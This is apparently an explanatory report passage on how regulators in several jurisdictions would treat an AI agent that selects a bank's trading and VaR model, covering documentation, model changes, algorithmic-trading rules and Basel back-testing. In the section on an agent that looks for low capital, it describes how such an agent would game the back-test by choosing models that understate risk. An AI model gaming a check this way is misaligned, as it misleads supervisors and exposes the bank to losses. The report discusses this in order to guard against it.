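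Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the start date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems for firms in Singapore, and 7 October 2028 for those on staff capability and on controls over the life cycle of an AI system. Most of the requirements that apply to a model search would presumably be life-cycle controls, and so would start in 2028.

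### Whether the agent counts as a model

Under SR 26-2, the agent probably doesn't meet the definition of a model even without the exclusion for agentic AI, because it produces proposals, not numerical estimates. British banks can't rely on that distinction as easily, because the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* allows both inputs and outputs to be qualitative. It also keeps the words "mathematical" and "techniques", which the US agencies deleted. A language model fits this definition when it suggests trying deeper trees based on a history of backtests, because it applies statistical techniques to turn one text into another.

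Elsewhere in SS1/23, the PRA describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and a suggestion to try deeper trees is none of these. A bank that raised this objection would probably not convince a supervisor, because the description comes from a background section, while the definition is the text that firms are supposed to adopt.

The PRA also says firms should consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to complex, deterministic methods that are not models but have a material bearing on business decisions. A grid search is an example because it follows fixed rules and applies no theory. The agent is not deterministic, so this provision does not strictly cover it, but it would be odd for a firm to control a grid search but not a program whose choices are far less constrained.

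Canada's OSFI defines a model more broadly still, as anything that applies assumptions or statistical methods to data to produce a result, explicitly including AI and machine learning. A model has a component that takes in data, one that identifies relationships between inputs, and one that presents outputs in a form useful to business lines and control functions. The agent likewise takes in the history of earlier runs, looks for relationships between settings and scores, and presents a recommended model. When commenters asked for a narrower definition, OSFI replied that it had left this one "intentionally broad".

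In Canada, the full requirements apply to a model only if the bank decides that its inherent risk is more than negligible. The risk rating depends partly on the model's level of autonomy, so a negligible rating would be hard to defend for an agent that picks VaR models. Even if the bank gave the agent that rating, it should still record the agent's identifier, description, rating, owner, developer and origin. A bank that refused to classify the agent as a model might still have to examine it when reviewing the forecast, because OSFI says a review may cover third-party platforms and components used in model development.

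The ECB's guide covers the agent only indirectly. The agent calculates no capital, so it needs no permission of its own. The boosted-tree model fits the ECB's description of machine learning, which covers complex techniques with many parameters and limited explainability but excludes linear and logistic regression. Banks must rate the complexity of each capital model, and the ECB mentions the degree of automation as one consideration. It may have meant automation in running the model, but a bank could reasonably count an automated search as well. A higher complexity rating makes the bank more likely to classify the model as material, which means more validation and reporting to management.

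The guide's rules on outsourcing may also apply if the agent runs on a vendor's language model, because the ECB counts a third party's involvement in any task related to internal models as outsourcing. Renting computers to train a model surely does not amount to outsourcing its development, because the bank still makes the choices. Using a vendor's system to choose the features and settings is much closer, because the system does work that the bank's developers would otherwise do.

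If the outsourcing rules do apply, the contract should give supervisors full and timely access to the information they need, which for an externally developed model includes all its development details. The vendor should also help the bank answer the ECB's questions. Vendors are unlikely to agree to give such access to the inner workings of their language models. A bank would still have most of the development details if its own systems recorded everything the agent received, proposed and ran.

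In Singapore the definition of a model hardly matters, because the scope of the guidelines depends on the technology, and the agent and the boosted trees are both AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions answer for AI that vendors and other third parties develop, operate or provide. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

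### The reasons for choosing one model over others

SS1/23 and E-23 make it difficult to justify a choice of model without a record of every rejected candidate, though neither explicitly requires one. The PRA expects development testing to include clear criteria for choosing between candidate models. It also expects firms to compare a model's output with alternative approaches and benchmarks where possible. Independent reviewers examine the quality and extent of the development evidence, including how the choice of variables during model selection affected the output. They would have little of this evidence if they saw only the selected model.

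The PRA also specifies who the developer is, which SR 26-2 leaves unclear. Under SS1/23, firms should document a developer for every model, a team or individual accountable for ensuring that research, testing and model selection follow the firm's standards. If the desk were in London, it could not list the agent as the sole developer.

In Canada, OSFI expects "performance and other criteria for model selection", along with standards for documenting the developers' tests and analyses. The agent ran the 200 backtests on a developer's behalf, so the natural reading is that these standards cover all of them, including those for models that weren't selected. The documentation should also cover the role of expert judgement, including which experts took part and how they affected the output. For an agent's search, an accurate record might show that an expert chose the target and the score and that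 nobody reviewed the features. OSFI also wants development practices to be repeatable. A bank can repeat the procedure by giving an agent the same brief, data and budget, but it can't count on getting the same model.

Expectations for repeatability are harder to meet in the euro area than in Britain. Under SS1/23, an independent expert should be able to replicate the final model's parameter estimates and results, and the desk can meet that expectation by storing the selected model's code, data, settings and random seed. In its guide, the ECB calls for documentation that allows replication of a machine-learning component "including a determination of the parameters and hyperparameters". It also says banks should store random seeds and, for some methods such as boosting, the exact order of the training observations.

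The agent chose the depth and number of the trees, which are hyperparameters. If replication means repeating the search, the desk's model fails, because the agent might choose a different model the second time.

On a more lenient reading, a complete trial log would be enough. A validator could use it to retrain all 200 recorded candidates, recompute their scores and confirm that the same candidate wins under the stated criterion. This would show that the chosen settings were the best of those tried, but not why the agent tried the ones it did. That seems a sensible standard, since human developers can't fully reconstruct their hunches either, and supervisors have never expected them to. The ECB has not confirmed that it would accept this, so a bank planning to use an agent for a capital model should ask before it starts.

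The ECB comes closest to describing a trial log in a passage on IT systems. As best practice, a bank's infrastructure should help track "all steps, criteria and choices" in the process related to the functioning of machine-learning models. The references to choices and model versions suggest that this covers more than the daily operation of the finished model, although "functioning" could mean only that. The ECB gives auditability as one purpose of the tracking.

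Banks also need to justify the choice. The ECB expects them to avoid unnecessary complexity by weighing it against the gain in performance, and to set hyperparameters by how well the model generalises to new data. Validators should pay particular attention to results on data not used to train the model or choose its hyperparameters. The Sharpe ratio of 1.6 is not such a result, because it comes from the 1,000 days on which the agent compared its candidates. Validators can use results from the 250 holdout days for this purpose, provided that the agent never received any feedback from them.

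The log of rejected candidates can help the desk justify a complex model. If every simple candidate did much worse than the boosted trees, the log is the best evidence the bank has for the added complexity, but the bank will struggle to justify the trees if a linear regression performed almost as well. The ECB also expects an economic rationale for a model and its inputs. Neither a high backtest score nor an explanation the agent wrote after seeing that score provides one.

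MAS's four headline expectations cover accountability, risk management across the AI life cycle, third parties and proportionality, and none is specific to model selection. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the proposed life-cycle controls, which included testing, monitoring and change management in proportion to risk.

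MAS published a separate white paper with financial and technology firms in July 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that it proposes checkpoints to verify and record an agent's intended actions before the agent carries them out. The participants tested the framework in areas such as payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, but the reported tests did not include model development. The idea would still be easy to apply to automated model selection. If the system logs each candidate model before running it, a run that crashes or that someone abandons still leaves a record, whereas a log written afterwards may contain only the successful runs. The white paper is a proposal, and no bank has to follow it.

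### Models that change themselves

The PRA and the ECB both use the term "dynamic models" for models that can adapt, recalibrate or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs, and neither prohibits them. The PRA specifies that such changes include automatic recalculation of hyperparameters. An agent that searches every night and installs the best model it finds would make the desk's forecasting system dynamic under both definitions.

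The PRA expects British firms to test material changes to a model, including changes that build up over time in a dynamic model. Each firm sets its own criteria for what is material. The test, which the PRA calls parallel outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's response to comments on the draft, explains that it merged an expectation on dynamic recalibration with the one on model change. A model that recalibrates itself therefore goes through much the same process as one that a person has changed.

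The ECB is stricter and more specific. A bank should justify using a dynamic model at all, and monitor how each update affects the model's outputs and logic. Its controls should prevent the model from automatically installing material changes, or smaller changes that the bank must report to the ECB in advance. The monitoring should show when a series of small automatic changes amounts to a material one, since EU law forbids banks from splitting a material change into smaller ones.

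Suppose each night's new model lowers the VaR of a fixed portfolio by 0.5%. No single change looks important, but after 21 trading days, about a month, the VaR is 10% lower ($0.995^{21} \approx 0.90$). A bank that checked only each night's change could miss this. Banks in the euro area should add the changes up.

Banks also have to distinguish changes to market-risk models from maintenance. EU rules define maintenance as keeping a model aligned with its data, correcting errors and making minor adjustments, strictly within the approved methods and processes. Refitting the same boosted trees each night on the latest data would plausibly count as maintenance, but replacing them with another type of model, or adding features that the ECB has never seen, would not. An agent could therefore propose a new capital model every night, but it could install one only if the change was small enough to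 need no advance notice.

From 1 October 2026, the ECB will allow banks to introduce material changes to credit-risk models soon after submitting a complete application, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models*. The bank's internal control function must first confirm that the new model complies. If the change would lower the bank's risk weights, the ECB (2026) limits the capital benefit with a floor until it has investigated the model on site. It carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, more than 90% of them at banks' own request. The faster route does not help this desk, because VaR is a market-risk measure, and each material change to a credit-risk model still needs an application.

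OSFI gives less direction. Its guideline says that model modifications, including changes to parameters, should prompt a review. Taken literally, this would require a review after every nightly refit, or about 252 a year. OSFI almost certainly did not intend this, because it also lets the risk rating determine the extent and frequency of reviews and expects banks to set criteria for material modifications. It says banks should have processes for "autonomous re-parametrization" but leaves the design to them.

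OSFI also wants banks to track changes in external dependencies, such as version updates. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a selection agent, the agent may search differently the next night even though the bank has changed nothing. The bank's record should show when the vendor replaced the model.

### The four regimes compared

| | Britain | Canada | Euro area | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
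| Does the definition cover the agent? | Probably, since a model's output can be qualitative | Yes, but the full requirements depend on its risk | Not as a capital model, though outsourcing rules may apply | Yes, as with all AI technologies |
| What should the bank document about its choice? | Criteria for selecting between candidates, and enough detail to replicate the final model's results | Selection criteria, developers' tests and the role of expert judgement | Reasons for the model's structure and complexity, and a replicable account of how it set the hyperparameters | Life-cycle controls in proportion to risk; no headline expectation on rejected candidates |
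| What about models that change themselves? | Test material changes, including gradual ones, against actual outcomes | Review modifications and have processes for autonomous changes | Justify and monitor them, block automatic material changes and add up small ones | Change management was among the proposed controls; consultation on agents due in 2027 |
| Is it binding, and on whom? | Expectations for firms with permission to use their own capital models; in effect since May 2024 | Expectations for all federally regulated institutions, including foreign branches, from May 2027 | A guide to binding law for capital models at banks the ECB directly supervises; in effect | Expectations for all financial institutions, in phases from October 2027 and October 2028 |

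### The same desk outside the United States

The fictional US bank could run its desk through a London subsidiary with permission to use its own market-risk model, through a Toronto branch, through a Frankfurt subsidiary under direct ECB supervision, or through a Singapore office. It would use the same data, agent and 200 candidates in each place.

If the agent picked a language model that writes the forecast directly, the forecast would fall outside SR 26-2 but remain within scope in Britain, Canada and Singapore. In the euro area, a language model used for capital would easily fit the ECB's description of machine learning, but the bank would have great difficulty explaining and replicating its forecasts. Letting the agent consider such models would waste part of its search, and the bank might do better to exclude them from the start.

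The bank would also find it harder to dismiss the last step of the VaR calculation as arithmetic, because the British and Canadian definitions, unlike the one in SR 26-2, do not require a model to be complex. Multiplying the desk's risk target by 2.33 applies a statistical assumption to data, which is enough to meet either definition. Even if a London firm classified the step as a deterministic calculation, the PRA would expect clearly documented controls over it.

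Under SS1/23, each model should have a statement of purpose and design objectives, and development tests should measure performance against those objectives. The agent ranked its candidates only by Sharpe ratio, but the objectives of a model that also feeds VaR would have to include accurate forecasts of large losses. The London desk would need to test the winner on this second criterion, and preferably rank all 200 candidates again. If it had kept only their Sharpe ratios, it would have to retrain them first.

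The way the desk sizes its positions makes later model changes harder to control. Because the volatility forecast cancels out of the reported VaR, a bank that measured the materiality of a change by its effect on that figure would find no effect, even if the agent had replaced the whole model. On a fixed holding of $100 million, replacing a model that forecasts daily volatility of 1.25% with one that forecasts 1% would cut VaR by 20%, from about $2.91 million to $2.33 million. The PRA's before-and-after comparison would help show which forecast was more accurate, as long as the desk applied it to the volatility forecast as well as the reported VaR.

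The model would require the most work in Frankfurt if the bank used it to calculate capital requirements. The ECB expects banks to validate a model when it is new and every year after that, and to include an in-depth review of highly complex or dynamic models in the annual audit plan. It also expects developers, validators, auditors, senior managers and board members to know enough about machine learning to do their jobs, so a desk that lets an agent do the research in a few hours would still need people who understand the result. If the bank stopped using the forecast for VaR but kept it for trading, nearly all of this detailed guidance would no longer apply, but the forecast would still be in scope in London, Toronto and Singapore.

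Some of these differences are not yet in effect. In December 2026, only the London and Frankfurt subsidiaries would have to meet these expectations. The Toronto branch would have until May 2027, and the Singapore office until October 2027 for oversight and October 2028 for life-cycle controls. On those dates, the desk may still be using a model selected by a search it runs now, and it cannot recreate a missing trial log afterwards.

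## Binding rules for trading algorithms and market-risk capital

Departing from SR 26-2 or SS1/23 does not in itself break the law, but a bank has less choice under two other sets of rules. One governs firms whose programs set or send orders to exchanges. The other governs banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. Both can apply to the fictional desk's boosted-tree model, regardless of how the bank classifies the agent that chose it.

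### When a forecast becomes algorithmic trading

The main European rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which supervisors usually call RTS 6. It has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept a version in its own law when it left the EU, so the desk would have to comply in both Frankfurt and London.

RTS 6 covers firms engaged in algorithmic trading, in which a computer determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reads that definition broadly. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm is engaged in algorithmic trading when a program calculates the quantity of an order, even if a trader approves every order. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does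 not count, unless the execution is algorithmic.

The desk is in scope because a program sets the quantity, using a sizing rule that calculates the position from the volatility forecast. It would be out of scope if traders read the forecast, chose their own positions and placed the orders by hand.

The selection agent is probably not a trading algorithm. ESMA defines a trading algorithm as a set of computerised instructions that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, and the agent only chose the model that does so. An agent that installs a new model every night is harder to classify, because its choices affect the next morning's order quantities without human intervention.

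### What RTS 6 requires

Before deploying an algorithm, a firm needs a defined method for developing and testing it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. They must be run separately from the firm's live systems. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the strategy's positions.

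The position limit is important for this desk because its holding grows as the volatility forecast falls. If the forecast were too low, a $150 million limit would stop the desk from doubling its usual $100 million holding, even if no one had noticed the error.

Each year the firm must assess itself and produce a validation report. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies. "Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in model risk management. The tests in RTS 6 mainly cover safe and orderly trading, and a strategy could pass them all while losing money. None of them establishes whether the forecasts are accurate or whether a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 was luck.

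Article 5(7) contains the record-keeping duty that comes closest to covering a model search. For every material change to its trading software, a firm must keep records that let it determine when the change was made, what it was, "the person that has made the change" and the person who approved it. An entry naming the agent as the maker would not fit that wording, so the bank has to name whoever ran or supervised the agent. Article 5(7) still applies if traders execute all the algorithm's orders by hand, although most of Article 5's testing and authorisation requirements do not.

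### What European regulators have added about AI

ESMA (2026) published its briefing on 26 February 2026 as a non-binding tool for national supervisors. Neither RTS 6 nor the directive it supplements mentions AI, so the briefing applies existing provisions to it. ESMA says supervisors should check how a firm's annual self-assessment accounts for its use of AI. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

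That inference covers the boosted trees, but it less clearly covers the agent's reasons for picking them. A firm could explain how the trees turn data into positions without knowing why the agent tried that configuration. The briefing comes closer to automated selection when it lists retraining or modifying machine-learning components among the changes that should make a firm consider retesting. Like the ECB, ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

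A firm that uses a vendor's algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6. If the desk bought its agent from a vendor, the desk would still have to answer a supervisor's questions about the resulting model.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published less that is relevant to the desk. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how a sample of principal trading firms complied with RTS 6. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that the quality of the firms' self-assessments and validation processes had improved. In November 2026 the FCA added a page called *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, its main concern is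 agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. An agent that runs backtests in a research environment does none of these, but the page would become much more relevant if the desk gave the agent permission to trade.

### The US rules

The US market access rule applies to orders, not to the models behind them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires broker-dealers with direct access to an exchange to establish, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures. These include automatic limits that block orders above a preset size or credit threshold. The rule would affect the bank's desk through the affiliate or outside broker that sends its orders to the exchange, and that broker can comply fully without knowing that an agent chose the model.

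FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of these controls as the basis for an annual certification by the firm's chief executive. The page also links to a 2016 notice under which people at a broker-dealer who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies must register with FINRA. A selection agent cannot register, so a broker-dealer that lets one design a strategy should presumably register the person who directs it, which is similar to the PRA's demand for a named developer.

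Rule 17a-4 sets how long broker-dealers must keep their records. It works from a list, and research backtests are not on it.

| Rule | What the firm keeps | For how long | Does the agent's trial log count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 5(7) | Date, nature, maker and approver of each material software change | No period stated | Only the entry for the model that the firm deploys |
| RTS 6, Article 9 | Annual validation report | No period stated | As supporting evidence |
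| RTS 6, Article 28 | Orders sent by high-frequency traders | Five years | No |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Description of controls, annual reviews and chief executive's certifications | Descriptions until three years after they go out of use; the rest for three years | No |
| Rule 17a-4 | Listed business records, including communications | Three years for many, six for the main ledgers | Not as such, though some messages in it may |

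None of these rules expressly requires a firm to record the 199 rejected candidates, which never became changes to the trading software. A European firm could still bring those candidates within the rules through its own procedures, because RTS 6 requires its development method to address record-keeping. ESMA expects supervisors to assess compliance from the firm's documentation. If the method calls for a log of every candidate, a firm that runs a search without one departs from its own procedure, and a supervisor can ask it to explain.

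In the United States, the best argument for keeping the log rests on the entry for communications, which includes internal messages about the broker-dealer's business. A summary that the agent emails to the head trader probably qualifies. A prompt sent to a vendor's language model is much less certain to qualify, but a cautious broker-dealer would keep it anyway.

The retention periods are also poorly suited to models, because a three-year period that starts at the record's creation can end while the model is still in use. It would be more sensible to keep the log until the model is retired and for several years afterwards.

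### How a supervisor approves a capital model

Banks must hold capital against losses in their trading books. They can calculate the amount using a standard formula set by regulators or, with permission, their own models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international standards for this, which bind banks only once national authorities adopt them.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval before it uses a model to calculate market-risk capital. The supervisor must be satisfied that the risk management system is conceptually sound, that the bank has enough skilled staff in trading, risk control and audit, and that the model has a record of reasonable accuracy. The supervisor can also require a period of live testing before approval. After approval, the bank must validate the model at least once a year and get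 the supervisor's consent before making any significant change.

The standards make an independent risk control unit responsible for designing and implementing the bank's market-risk system, and they require a third unit, separate from both the designers and the traders, to validate the models. The desk's model would have difficulty meeting the design requirement because the trading desk commissioned the agent and told it to rank candidates by Sharpe ratio. The risk control unit could adopt the winning model, but it would then be responsible for a design that someone else chose for another purpose. Running its own search with its own objective would probably be easier to defend.

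Validators must also show that a model's assumptions do not underestimate risk, and the Basel Committee says this may include reviewing the assumption of a normal distribution. The 2.33 in the desk's VaR formula depends on that assumption. Stock returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies, so 2.33 is likely to be too low even if the volatility forecast is right.

The bank should give its supervisor access to the model's specifications and parameters on request. It must also document the model well, for instance in a manual that explains its empirical techniques, but the standards do not mention rejected candidate models.

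### The back-test and its arithmetic

A bank with an approved model must check each day whether its loss exceeded its one-day 99% VaR. If it did, the day counts as an exception. Under a companion chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank makes this comparison with its actual profit or loss and again with a hypothetical one, calculated as if the previous evening's positions had not changed. The larger of the two exception counts applies. A day on which the bank cannot produce a figure also counts as an exception, even if the cause is a system failure.

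Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts results into three zones and multiplies the model's risk figure by a number that depends on the zone:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | Rises with each exception, from 1.70 for five to 1.92 for nine |
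| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The older version of the test has the same boundaries, but its multiplier runs from 3 to 4. In both versions, five exceptions raise the requirement by about 13% and ten raise it by a third.

The boundaries come from the binomial distribution. If each day has the same probability $p$ of an exception, independently of the others, the probability of exactly $k$ exceptions in 250 days is

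$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\, p^{k}\, (1-p)^{250-k}$$

For an accurate model, $p = 0.01$, and the probability of no exceptions is $0.99^{250}$, or 8.1%. Each further term follows from the one before:

$$P(k+1) = P(k) \times \frac{250-k}{k+1} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

So the probability of one exception is 8.1% × 250/99, or 20.5%. Repeating the calculation for models whose VaR really covers only 98% or 97% of days gives the following:

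| Exceptions | True coverage 99% | True coverage 98% | True coverage 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| **4 or fewer** | **89.2%** | **43.9%** | **12.8%** |
| **5 or more** | **10.8%** | **56.1%** | **87.2%** |

An accurate model has an 11% chance of landing outside the green zone through bad luck, and a model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate has a 44% chance of staying in it. Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark and has supervisors ask banks in the amber zone for more information before acting.

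The test is better at finding large errors. If the desk forecasts volatility of 1% when it is actually 1.25%, its VaR covers about 97% of days, and a year of back-testing would put the desk in the amber or red zone about 87% of the time. These figures assume that days are independent, but large losses tend to cluster in turbulent periods, so a model that reacts slowly can have several exceptions in a fortnight and then none for months.

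### An agent that looks for low capital

Because capital is expensive, a bank might tell an agent to find the model with the lowest capital figure that stays in the green zone. That instruction is likely to produce a model that understates risk.

Suppose the candidates use the same volatility forecast and differ only in how high they set VaR relative to it. The agent can lower VaR as long as the past 250 days contain no more than four exceptions, so it stops at the year's fifth-largest loss, measured relative to the forecast. If the days are independent and conditions stay the same, a new loss exceeds the fifth-largest of 250 earlier ones with an average probability of 5/251, or about 2%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The bank's "99%" VaR therefore covers about 98% of days. If returns are normally distributed, this VaR is about 12% too low, because 98% coverage takes 2.05 standard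 deviations and 99% coverage takes 2.33.

The model has a 50% chance of five or more exceptions in the following year's back-test, compared with 11% for an accurate model. It will have that many only if the fifth-largest loss of the new year is bigger than the fifth-largest of the old year, and either year is equally likely to have the bigger one.

A search over models that differ in other ways gives the agent more chances to pass. A candidate with true coverage of 97% has only a 12.8% chance of passing, but with ten such candidates and independent exceptions, the chance that at least one passes would be 75%. With ten candidates at 98%, it would be more than 99%. Real candidates face the same bad days, so their exceptions overlap and these chances are lower. But a flexible model can learn to raise VaR just before the particular bad days in the sample and keep it low the rest of the time.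 It would then pass with an even lower average VaR, with little reason to expect that it would raise VaR before the next bad day.

The higher multipliers do not remove the incentive. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which explains the older test, sets the increase for five exceptions to bring a model with 98% coverage roughly back to the 99% standard. But such a model will often have four exceptions or fewer, and its multiplier then does not increase. Weighting each multiplier in the current scale by its probability gives an average of about 1.66 for that model and 1.53 for an accurate one. Because its risk figure is 12% lower, the model with 98% coverage still needs about 4% less capital on average. The saving is about the same at 97% coverage.

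This calculation assumes normal returns and leaves out everything a supervisor can do besides raising the multiplier. In serious cases the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model, which would cost the bank far more than 4%. Under the older guidance, a bank in the amber zone also has to show that its model is fundamentally sound to avoid the increase. The bank must document and explain every exception, and "bad luck" is one of the explanations the Basel Committee recognises. Bad luck is a poor explanation if the agent picked the model because it had just few enough exceptions the year before. A trial log that included the agent's objective would show this, so the log could be evidence against the bank as well as for it.

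On the fictional desk, the volatility forecast cancels out of the reported VaR, so the same bias would show up in the size of the holding. A forecast that is 12% too low lets the desk hold about $113 million of stock, where an accurate forecast would allow $100 million. An agent told to maximize the stock held for a given VaR would search for forecasts that are too low.

A better objective penalises VaR for being wrong in either direction. For a loss $L$ and a reported VaR of $V$, one standard choice is

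$$S(L, V) = \begin{cases} 0.99\,(L - V) & \text{if } L > V \\ 0.01\,(V - L) & \text{if } L \le V \end{cases}$$

The average score is lowest when $V$ is the true 99% VaR. A dollar of loss above VaR raises the score 99 times as much as a dollar of unused VaR, but days with unused VaR are about 99 times as common. An agent that minimises this score gains nothing on average from understating risk, although with 250 days and only two or three large losses it can still be misled by chance. The bank can then run the back-test on days withheld from the agent. The test was designed to check a model that a bank had already chosen, and it loses much of its value once an agent can search for models that pass it.

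### The newer desk-level tests

The zones apply to a bank's whole trading book. In a bank with $200 billion of assets, an error in one desk's $2.33 million VaR could easily go unnoticed in the total. The revised Basel standards therefore also require each trading desk to qualify to use internal models. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within a year must use the standard formula.

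The limit of 12 exceptions is generous. By a binomial calculation, a desk whose VaR covers only 97% of days has a 96% chance of passing the 99% test, and a desk whose VaR covers 95% passes about half the time. An agent that lowered VaR until the desk had 12 exceptions would set it at the thirteenth-largest loss, and new losses would exceed that level on about 5% of days. If returns were normal, the desk's VaR would be 30% too low. If many desks used the same agent, the bank-wide test would probably expose the problem, but a single desk could go unnoticed.

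Desks must pass a second test, called profit-and-loss attribution. It compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model produces from the day's market movements with the hypothetical profit or loss from the bank's own pricing systems. A desk is in the green zone if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the difference between their distributions, is below 0.09. The desk loses the use of the model if the correlation is below 0.70 or the statistic is above 0.12. The test detects missing risk factors and crude pricing. For a desk that holds ordinary shares, the two results should nearly match even if the volatility forecast is badly wrong, so the test offers little protection against an agent that selects models for their low risk figures.

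The revised standards restrict such an agent more effectively through the desk-level back-test, where the VaR must weight all observations from the last 12 months equally. The Basel Committee also does not allow a bank to rescale past volatility in a way that shortens the observation period. A boosted-tree forecast that changes with each day's data does not obviously fit into that calculation. The desk could still use its forecast to size positions and set internal limits, but it would probably need a simpler model for this test.

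These tests have been slow to become law. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version to 1 January 2027, and the PRA proposed to start the internal-model part of the British version on 1 January 2028. The PRA would grant permission for individual trading desks. On those timetables, the desk would not face the new tests in Frankfurt or London in December 2026. The US agencies proposed desk-level approval in July 2023, but this would bind banks only once the agencies adopt a final rule. The US market-risk rule that took effect in 2013 uses the bank-wide zones, with the older multipliers of 3 to 4.

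## Recording the search and the choice

The trading and capital rules let a firm discard its records of the 199 candidates that the agent rejected. Neither the 2011 US guidance on model risk nor its replacement expressly calls for those records, but both describe documentation that a bank could hardly produce without them.

### The documentation clauses

The FDIC's version of SR 11-7 calls for documentation that an outsider can follow and describes comparison with alternative approaches as "a fundamental component of a sound modeling process". It also calls for documented evidence for "all model choices", including the data and the specific calculations, and a record of the purpose, design and results of the developers' tests.

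None of these clauses mentions a log of rejected candidates, and a bank could have met them with a table comparing its model with three or four alternatives. Such a table may be a fair summary when a developer has tried a dozen ideas by hand. After a search of 200 candidates, whoever prepares the table can pick the comparisons that make the chosen model look best. The model inventory does not record the rejected candidates either, because a variation needs its own entry only if it warrants a separate validation, and nobody validates a rejected candidate.

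SR 26-2 is looser. It says that "adequate" documentation helps with continuity, tracking exceptions and fixing models, but it no longer describes what an unfamiliar reader should be able to learn from the documentation. Comparison with alternative methods is now something that testing "may include". The guidance is firmer on validation, which involves assessing and documenting key modelling choices and the tests done during development. The evidence for choosing a tree depth of four, for example, is mainly the scores at other depths, which a validator can assess only if the developer kept them.

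The guidance that comes closest to calling for records of rejected candidates is from outside banking, and banks do not have to follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans.

Some evidence suggests that the extra records help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up without human help. They then asked a language model to judge whether each project contained a methodological flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with these records, about a quarter of its judgements were wrong.

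### The search plan

The desk should write down the terms of the search before the agent runs its first candidate.

| Item | The desk's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast next-day returns and volatility, to size positions and calculate the 99% VaR |
| Permitted data | One snapshot of 1,000 trading days, with validation days always after training days; the 250 holdout days closed to the agent and the team |
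| Candidate space | Linear regressions and boosted trees, using features from an approved list; no forecasts written by a language model |
| Metric | Sharpe ratio to rank candidates; a VaR score recorded for each |
| Budget | 200 candidates, counting runs that crash |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 200, with no extension after anyone has seen the scores |

Writing the purpose and the metric side by side makes it easy to notice that the model is meant for VaR but the candidates are ranked by Sharpe ratio. The desk may decide to accept this mismatch, but it should do so before the search selects a model, because afterwards it may be inclined to defend the result.

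The budget matters because the best score is less impressive when it comes from more attempts. Without a stopping rule, a team can extend a disappointing search until a candidate scores well. If the desk abandons the search after 60 candidates and starts again, it should record the first 60 in the new plan and continue the count from there.

When an agent writes its own code, the candidate space is the hardest item to fix in advance. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a way to draw up a full list first. Its system tests how far published findings depend on the analysts' choices. One agent lists the defensible options for each choice, and a separate agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. A fixed script then runs combinations of the surviving options for the choices that matter most. Across ten published studies, the first agent listed 1,857 options,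 and the second rejected 281 of them before the system produced any new estimates. The median cost was $56 per study.

A desk that worked this way would record every candidate before seeing any scores. But the agent could not learn from early results, so it might miss a good model that an adaptive search would find. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for a model that feeds VaR, but a desk looking for trading ideas might reject it.

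### The trial log

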